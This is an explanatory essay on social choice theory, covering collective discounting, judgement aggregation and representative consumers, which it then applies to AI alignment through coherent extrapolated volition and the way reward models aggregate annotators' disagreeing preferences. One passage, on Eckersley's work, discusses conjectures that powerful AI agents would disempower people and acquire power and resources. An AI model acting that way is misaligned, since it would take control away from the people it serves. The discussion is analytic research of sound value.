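Members who agree about the facts may still disagree about how long to wait. Economists usually represent patience by a discount factor, the present value a person gives to a unit of utility arriving one period later. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, and they share a household in which every benefit gives both of them the same utility when it arrives. They can have 10 units of utility now or 12.5 next period. The later benefit is worth 11.25 now to Ann, so she would wait, but only 6.25 to Bob, so he would take the 10. Postponing both options by the same number of periods doesn't change either person's preference.

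It can change the household's preference, though, if it adds up their utilities with equal weights.

| Choice | Value of the earlier 10 | Value of the later 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Now or in period 1 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 11.25 + 6.25 = 17.5 |
| In period 10 or period 11 | 3.49 + 0.01 = 3.50 | 3.92 + 0.01 = 3.93 |

The household prefers 10 now to 12.5 next period, but today it prefers 12.5 in period 11 to 10 in period 10. Bob currently values a unit of utility in period 10 at about a thousandth of a unit now, while Ann values it at about a third. Ann therefore decides almost every choice about the distant future. When period 10 arrives, Bob values utility in that period as much as Ann does, so the household reverses its choice and takes the 10.

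Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this problem extends beyond weighted sums. If members have different discount factors, any smooth collective utility function that respects unanimity and is time consistent must follow a single member's preferences. Here, a function is time consistent if its ranking of two streams of benefits does not change when both move to a later date, or when a benefit common to both changes. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because it produces cycles unless the available streams are severely limited.

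Their result also makes it harder to infer individual preferences from group behaviour. If people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum of their utilities values a benefit *t* periods away at 1/(1 + *t*) of its immediate value. This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists use to describe people who make patient plans and then give in to temptation. A researcher who treated the whole population as one person could conclude that people are impulsive, even if every one of them is consistent. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person who balances motives of differing patience might behave the same way.

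*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) describes an experiment in which participants chose streams of payments for other people, to whom the experimenters had assigned different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants put extra weight on the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that the theorem combines two separate requirements. The first is that a plan that is best today should still be best tomorrow, and the second is that the group should evaluate the future in the same way whenever it chooses. A group can meet the first requirement if it gives up the second and multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. If Ann and Bob start with equal weights, their weights in period *t* have the ratio 0.9ᵗ to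 0.5ᵗ. By period 10, Ann outweighs Bob by about 357 to 1, and the household waits for the 12.5 as it had planned.

This is the same device as the shifting weights in the cake example, with discount factors in place of probabilities. Millner and Heal also point out that the planners in the laboratory made each choice only once. The experiment therefore could not test whether they would abandon a plan as time passed.

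To defend changing weights, Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later Ada has spent most of hers, while Bertha has saved. A planner who always gave the twins equal weight would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha, since Ada has already enjoyed spending her share. Millner and Heal think fixed weights may better describe decisions across generations, such as how much oil a country should extract each year, because the people alive at the time will weigh their own opinions afresh.

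The case for changing the weights is weaker when the impatient person has not yet enjoyed anything. Bob's weight falls as time passes, regardless of what he receives. If nothing good was available in the first nine periods, he would have almost no say in period 10, despite having gained nothing from his larger weight earlier.

### Judgements that do not fit together

Many groups have to give reasons for their decisions, and a group's reasons can conflict even when each member's reasons are consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine a company's employee-owners deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective, and they could bear the loss of pay.

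| Question | Employee 1 | Employee 2 | Employee 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the guard be effective? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we give up the rise? | No | No | No | No |

A majority accepts each of the three premises, but everyone rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found it in courts. A majority of judges may find that a contract was valid, and a majority may find that the defendant breached it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable.

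List and Pettit proved that other voting methods face the same difficulty. Suppose a group has to judge two independent claims and also whether both are true. No method can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent and complete individual judgements.
- The group's own judgements are always consistent and complete.
- All members count equally.
- The group's judgement on each claim depends only on the members' judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

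In Condorcet's example, majorities accept "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", which can't all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, follows from a later, more general theorem about judgements of this kind.

A group can avoid inconsistency by dropping the last condition. If the employees vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, they give up the pay rise, although all three oppose this. Their opposition resembles the gentlemen's agreement to fight, because each employee rejects the plan for a reason that the other two think mistaken. But all three would lose pay, so their shared opposition is harder to dismiss than that of judges deciding someone else's case. If the employees vote only on the conclusion, they keep the rise but have no agreed reason for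 doing so.

Groups face the same problem when they settle related questions at different times. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Another majority vote could commit it to policies that it can't carry out together. To keep its policies consistent, the party may have to overrule the September majority or revise one of its earlier decisions.

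List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents over and above their members, whereas Buchanan thought that only individuals choose. The employees' vote gives List and Pettit some support. If the employees vote on the premises, their company acts on a conclusion that none of them accepts, so we can't explain its decision by finding a member who wanted it. The members' votes and the procedure they adopted still explain it completely. A group may count as an agent because its procedures keep its judgements consistent, but this doesn't require any mind besides those of its members.

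### One consumer for a whole market

Economists often treat a country's households as one "representative consumer" who has their total income and buys everything they buy. This can fail even when every household is consistent. Suppose Ann and Bob each have $10 a week to spend on fruit.

| Prices | Ann buys | Bob buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples $1, oranges $2 | 5 oranges | 4 apples, 3 oranges | 4 apples, 8 oranges |
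| Apples $2, oranges $1 | 3 apples, 4 oranges | 5 apples | 8 apples, 4 oranges |

Ann's choices are consistent. She must like her second basket better, because in the second week she could have bought her first one for $5. In the first week, the second basket would have cost $11, more than she had. Bob's choices are consistent for the same reason, with the weeks reversed. But in each week, a single consumer with $20 could have bought the other week's total for $16. If that consumer always preferred more fruit, she would have to prefer each total to the other, which is impossible. The market therefore violates GARP, the consistency test economists apply to individuals.

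In 1953, the economist Terence Gorman worked out when total demand depends only on prices and total income, however households divide that income. The condition is that, at any given prices, every household, rich or poor, divides an extra dollar among goods in the same way. Tastes can still differ in other respects. Suppose Ann spends $50 plus a fifth of her income on fruit, and Bob spends $10 plus a fifth of his. Together they spend $60 plus a fifth of their total income, so moving income from one to the other doesn't change the total they spend on fruit.

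If Ann instead spent 10 cents of each extra dollar on fruit and Bob spent 40 cents, moving $100 from Ann to Bob would raise their total spending on fruit by $30. Prices and total income would not change, so a representative consumer would have no reason to buy more. Real households often differ in this way, since poor families spend more of an extra dollar on food than rich ones do.

When Gorman's condition holds, we can write each household's utility as *a* + *bm*, where *m* is its income. Both *a* and *b* depend on prices, but only *a* can differ between households. Adding up these utilities gives the representative consumer's utility function. This function can predict what the market will buy, but because *b* is the same for everyone, its value doesn't change when a dollar moves from a poor household to a rich one.

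Samuelson described another way for a group to behave like one consumer, in which a family pools its income and always divides the money to maximise a single ranking of its members' welfare. Markets don't redistribute income like this. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that, without restrictions on tastes and incomes, the total demand of consistent consumers can respond to prices in almost any way.

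Alan Kirman drew on these results in 1992 when he urged economists to abandon the representative consumer. Even if one consumer's choices matched a country's total demand, he argued, she might respond to a new tax differently from the country's households. She might also prefer a policy that every household opposed, and an economist who relied on her preferences would then recommend it.

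## What does this mean for AI systems meant to serve many people?

A company that trains one AI system for millions of users has a problem similar to the one economists have with the representative consumer. The system has to act on a single set of preferences even though its users' preferences differ. Writers on AI first discussed this problem for an imagined superintelligent machine, and later for chatbots trained on human feedback.

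### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B, and Fred would ask for that box if he knew. Extrapolation also drops desires that a person would disown. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI should not count the killing among his wishes.

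The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way and act where they agree. "Coherent" in the proposal's name refers to this agreement, not to a complete and transitive ranking. Yudkowsky adds that this isn't majority voting, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need more agreement to steer people towards a specific future than to prevent one. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, it would leave their options open. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would shut down safely.

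Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to Yudkowsky's proposal, because the proposal uses strength of preference and doesn't require the AI to rank every pair of outcomes. But Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and he calls his measures of confusion and unpredictability ad hoc. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Other people went on debating it for years.

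### The dispute over Arrow's theorem

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, asked what the AI should do if people's extrapolated beliefs converged but their preferences did not. He wanted its utility function to meet conditions much like Arrow's, and took the theorem to show that this is possible only if preferences are cardinal. He then argued that neuroscience had found cardinal preferences in the brain, with a natural unit in the rate at which neurons fire.

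Sen proved that cardinal utilities escape Arrow's result only if we can also compare them between people. Firing rates would make such comparisons possible if the same rate meant the same strength of preference in everyone. Wei Dai objected in the comments that a brain's scale may be an arbitrary one among many equivalent scales, and that it would be morally indefensible to give people influence on that basis. Another commenter imagined someone who alters his own brain to multiply all his utilities by 100. He would make the same decisions as before but have far more say in any collective choice. The blogger Scott Alexander worried that the measurements might capture what people want instead of what they approve of. That distinction matters because the proposal is meant to filter out desires that people disown.

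Two years later, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* granted that preferences are cardinal and argued that the AI would still fail, because Kalai and Schmeidler's impossibility theorem covers such preferences. The theorem assumes continuity, so the post concluded that the AI could avoid this result only by modelling people without a continuity axiom, which would rule out von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. This confuses the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom, which concerns one person's attitude to gambles, with the theorem's continuity condition, which rules out sudden jumps in the group's preferences. An AI could use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for everyone and avoid the impossibility by giving up another of the theorem's conditions, such as independence. The post considers weakening independence, and prefers that to an AI with intransitive preferences, which others could exploit.

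Yudkowsky asked in the comments what would go wrong if the AI added up everyone's utility functions. A commenter, Nisan, pointed to the theorem's continuity and independence requirements, but guessed that Yudkowsky wouldn't mind violating one of them. Qiaochu Yuan thought Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant than Arrow's, and warned against taking theorems too seriously because they often stop holding when their assumptions change slightly.

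In *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Alex Mennen had already used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an AI that satisfies the expected utility axioms but doesn't maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities may make a choice that is worse for all of them. His argument assumes a fixed population, such as everyone alive when the AI starts. If newcomers counted too, people could gain influence by creating or modifying others to share their wishes, and the AI could make its task easier by creating people who are easy to please.

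Dai pointed out that there were more negative results for people with different beliefs. Mennen replied that the AI could estimate probabilities better than anyone, so it should respect only the preferences people would share if they knew what it knew. Two men who agree to a duel because each expects to win would no longer agree to it if they had that knowledge. Dai thought this might depend on whether people start with the same beliefs, since those who don't can disagree even after seeing the same evidence.

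Harsanyi's theorem is more relevant than Arrow's for an AI that maximises expected utility. But it assumes that the group can rank all options, while Yudkowsky's AI would often refrain from choosing when people's wishes conflict. The theorem also doesn't specify how much weight each person's preferences get. Yudkowsky said he would refuse a deal that turned a whole star into paperclips for each small happy being he gained, even if he came out ahead. He suggested that a fair scale might depend on how much matter each side gets to use. This moral standard is his own, and the theorem would allow many others.

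### Should an AI be unsure what is good?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley set Arrow's theorem aside and used the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. One of these theorems produces a cycle among four populations like these, where a welfare level of 1, 2 or 3 means a life barely worth living.

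| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| W | 1,000 people at level 100 |
| X | 1,000 people at level 101 and a huge number at level 1 |
| Y | As many people as in X, all at level 2 |
| Z | As many people as in X, all at level 3 |

Four claims about them seem plausible:

- X is at least as good as W, because the first 1,000 people are better off and the others have lives worth living.
- Y is at least as good as X, because it is equal and almost everyone is better off.
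- Z is better than Y, because everyone is better off.
- W is at least as good as Z, because no number of barely worthwhile lives outweighs 1,000 excellent ones.

No complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four claims. Eckersley concludes that AI systems with power over people's lives should not have a utility function, and should instead leave gaps in their rankings or assign probabilities to different rankings. A system that leaves gaps must leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because transitivity would settle a single open one from the other three. If the system uses probabilities, the four claims' chances of being false add up to at least 100%, because every complete ranking violates at least one claim. At least one claim must therefore have a 25% or greater chance of being false. For a cycle of *n* claims, that minimum is 1/*n*.

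Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain agents will disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals. Neither result shows that uncertainty would make an AI safer. An uncertain agent can still maximise a single utility function. If it has one for each possible ranking, their probability-weighted average is also a utility function. Gaps in the ranking may not help either, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so every ranking the agent takes seriously might favour acquiring them.

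How an agent acts when it is unsure matters more. Eckersley suggests, among other things, that it should act only if its top option is more likely to be best than the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask a human. This could well prevent disasters, but mostly because the agent would ask a human.

Eckersley's theorems also concern choices that affect who exists, but he replies that a system that allocates doctors' time already affects how long people live and whether they have children. Philosophers usually respond to the cycle by rejecting one of the four claims, and Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one such answer into a powerful system while people disagree about it. This disagreement is a good reason for caution, but it would be just as good a reason if the four claims were consistent.

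### How reward models combine opinions

Companies that train chatbots usually ask people, called annotators, which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They use many of these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every response a score. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. They don't extrapolate anyone's volition. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what this training method does when annotators disagree.

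The standard method assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. If the annotators share one opinion and sometimes make mistakes, the fitted scores estimate that opinion. If their opinions differ, the fitting procedure instead combines them using a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

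That rule is close to the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues prove that if developers have unlimited data and can give each response any score, the scores rank responses by the average share of annotators who prefer each one to a randomly chosen rival. This follows because, in the best fit, the average share that the scores imply for each response equals its actual share, and a higher score always implies a higher share.

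If Condorcet's three voters are the annotators, two thirds of them support each preference in the cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use these numbers in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that no scores can fit a cycle. A would have to score about 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. The best fit gives A, B and C the same score, as if the annotators were indifferent.

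The result is stranger when the cycle is less even. Suppose annotators compare each pair equally often, and 60% prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C and 51% prefer C to A.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share implied by the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 54.7% |
| B over C | 55% | 49.7% |
| C over A | 51% | 45.7% |

The scores rank A first, C second and B last. This ranking goes against two majorities, although going against the 51% majority alone would have removed the cycle. Training can greatly magnify the small differences between scores. In theory, it multiplies each response's frequency by e^(βr), where r is the score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. If the three responses were equally common at first and β is 20, the chatbot will give A about 95% of the time, although a majority prefers C to A.

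Many developers first replace the annotators' individual choices with the majority's choice for each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, each response wins one contest, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes the group's ranking to a three-way tie.

The data also omit strength of preference. If each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses can produce the same results as one split between people who love the first and people who love the second. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to distinguish such populations, under some assumptions about how people choose.

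### Which conditions reward models can meet

When scores can be chosen freely, the standard method respects unanimous preferences but violates independence, as the Borda count does. Near-duplicates can therefore change the scores of other responses, just as listing five kinds of strawberry ice cream changed the ranking of chocolate and vanilla. This is a practical problem for chatbots, which can phrase one answer in hundreds of ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. It works, but developers must first decide what counts as close.

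A real reward model must score responses that no annotator has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model that adds up weighted features can violate even the Pareto condition. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that more flexible formulas can violate it too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some simple neural networks.

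The proposed explanation is that a reward model has a limited total weight to divide among its features. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and a single annotator cares twice as much about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Annotator's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The annotator prefers P to R and R to Q. P differs from the others mainly in detail, so with a cap on the total size of the weights, the best fit puts almost all the weight on detail. It then scores Q above R, even though it was fitted only to her preferences. With several annotators, no explicit cap is needed, because large differences in score fit the data poorly when annotators disagree, and this limits the weights.

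Hollender and Kraiczy also show that better data can solve the problem. Reward models that add up weighted features satisfy the Pareto condition, under some further assumptions, if the training comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are equally large. The scores can still contradict the majority's preferences, even when those preferences contain no cycle. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest applying the Pareto condition to a few written principles instead of to crowds of annotators, who seldom all agree. For example, a response that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another should get a higher score.

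Another solution is to correct the scores directly. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add an adjustment to each response's score. They look for the smallest adjustments that satisfy every unanimous preference and every majority preference left after they break any cycles. This always works for responses that annotators have compared, but a new response has no adjustment, so they also train the underlying formula to violate fewer of these preferences by itself. On real data from individual annotators, it produced 16.12% fewer violations than the standard method.

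More detailed features don't remove cycles. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model must give the same score to responses it can't distinguish, which loses information about what annotators prefer. But a model that can distinguish more responses has to fit more comparisons, some of which may form cycles. In their experiments, a moderate level of detail often gave the best fit. Cycles are also harder to avoid here than in elections, because a thousand possible responses form about 166 million sets of three, while three candidates form only one.

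### Alternatives to a single score

A system doesn't need a ranking if it draws its responses from a maximal lottery. This is the best lottery under Brandl and Brandt's rule, and no other lottery beats it on average. For the cycle with majorities of 60%, 55% and 51%, the system gives A about 31% of the time, B 6% and C 63%. B appears rarely because it loses heavily to A, and C, which loses only to B, appears most often. If one response beats every other, the lottery always picks that response.

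Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot towards such a mixture by having it compete with versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues report that when annotators choose according to the standard model and each provides one anonymous comparison, no other method can guarantee a significantly smaller worst-case loss of total utility. The method still counts only how many people prefer each option in a comparison, so it can't favour a minority with much more at stake.

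Developers can also train several reward models. Three of them, one for each of Condorcet's voters, would reproduce the two-thirds majorities that no single score can fit. The chatbot could then show several answers, write a statement that all sides accept, or use the reward model closest to the user's views. The last option is the obvious one for many requests, since two people who want different poems don't need a joint ranking of poems. But personal reward models may reinforce what people already believe, so some researchers want to limit them.

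Personalisation doesn't help when one decision, such as who gets a kidney, affects many people. For such decisions, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating each person's utilities separately and then combining them by an explicit rule. The paper uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify a weighted sum, and shows how to maximise it while limiting the harm to any person or group. It also considers following the preferences of one person chosen at random, which gives nobody a reason to lie about their own. That person isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, because no particular member always gets their way.

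Their proposal makes the choice of rule for combining preferences explicit, but it still has to compare the strength of different people's preferences. They infer utilities from how consistently each person chooses, so someone who picks A over B 95% of the time is assigned a utility difference of about 2.9 between the two, and someone who does so 60% of the time is assigned 0.4. Adding these utilities across people gives more influence to those who choose consistently, even though they may be choosing more carefully and not have stronger preferences.

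### Does Arrow's theorem make alignment impossible?

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that humanity has no coherent objective for an AI to serve. They cite wars, exploitation and environmental destruction, as well as Arrow's theorem, which they take to show that no definition of society's best interest can be fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. The theorem supports this only for a system that has to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions.

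Arrow's unrestricted domain condition requires a rule that works for every possible profile of preferences. An AI that extrapolated humanity's wishes once, for a fixed population, would have only one profile, so Samuelson's reply to Arrow would apply. The reply is weaker for a reward model, which applies one method to millions of prompts, each with its own pattern of disagreement.

Arrow's framework also limits a rule to using only rankings. Annotators who only pick the better of two responses provide little more than rankings. But developers could ask for grades or repeated choices, and Yudkowsky's proposal uses strength of preference. Using strength of preference avoids the theorem only if the system also compares it between people, which requires a moral judgement but involves no logical contradiction.

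Any system that gives each response a single score satisfies social ordering, the condition that the group's preferences be complete and transitive. A maximal lottery doesn't have to satisfy it, and neither does an AI that leaves people's options open when they disagree. Sornette and colleagues accept that people share the aim of humanity's survival, but object that this aim doesn't settle trade-offs. An AI could still act on it without a complete ranking of everything else.

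The remaining condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which standard reward models already violate. This is harmful when near-duplicate options change the scores, but it doesn't make the scores incoherent or let one annotator determine them. Reward models can also violate the Pareto condition, but Arrow's theorem isn't the cause, since these violations would disappear if the scores could be chosen freely.

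*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also invokes Arrow, but its main argument is different. It calls a system universally aligned if every group finds everything the system does morally acceptable, and argues that this is impossible whenever two groups disagree about some action. That doesn't follow. Suppose one group accepts either a blunt answer or a tactful one, and another accepts only a tactful one. They disagree about the blunt answer, but a tactful answer is acceptable to both.

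Their conclusion does hold when no available action is acceptable to everyone, because a system that has to act will then wrong someone by that person's own standards. But this can happen with only two people and two options, where majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions, so the problem doesn't come from Arrow's theorem.
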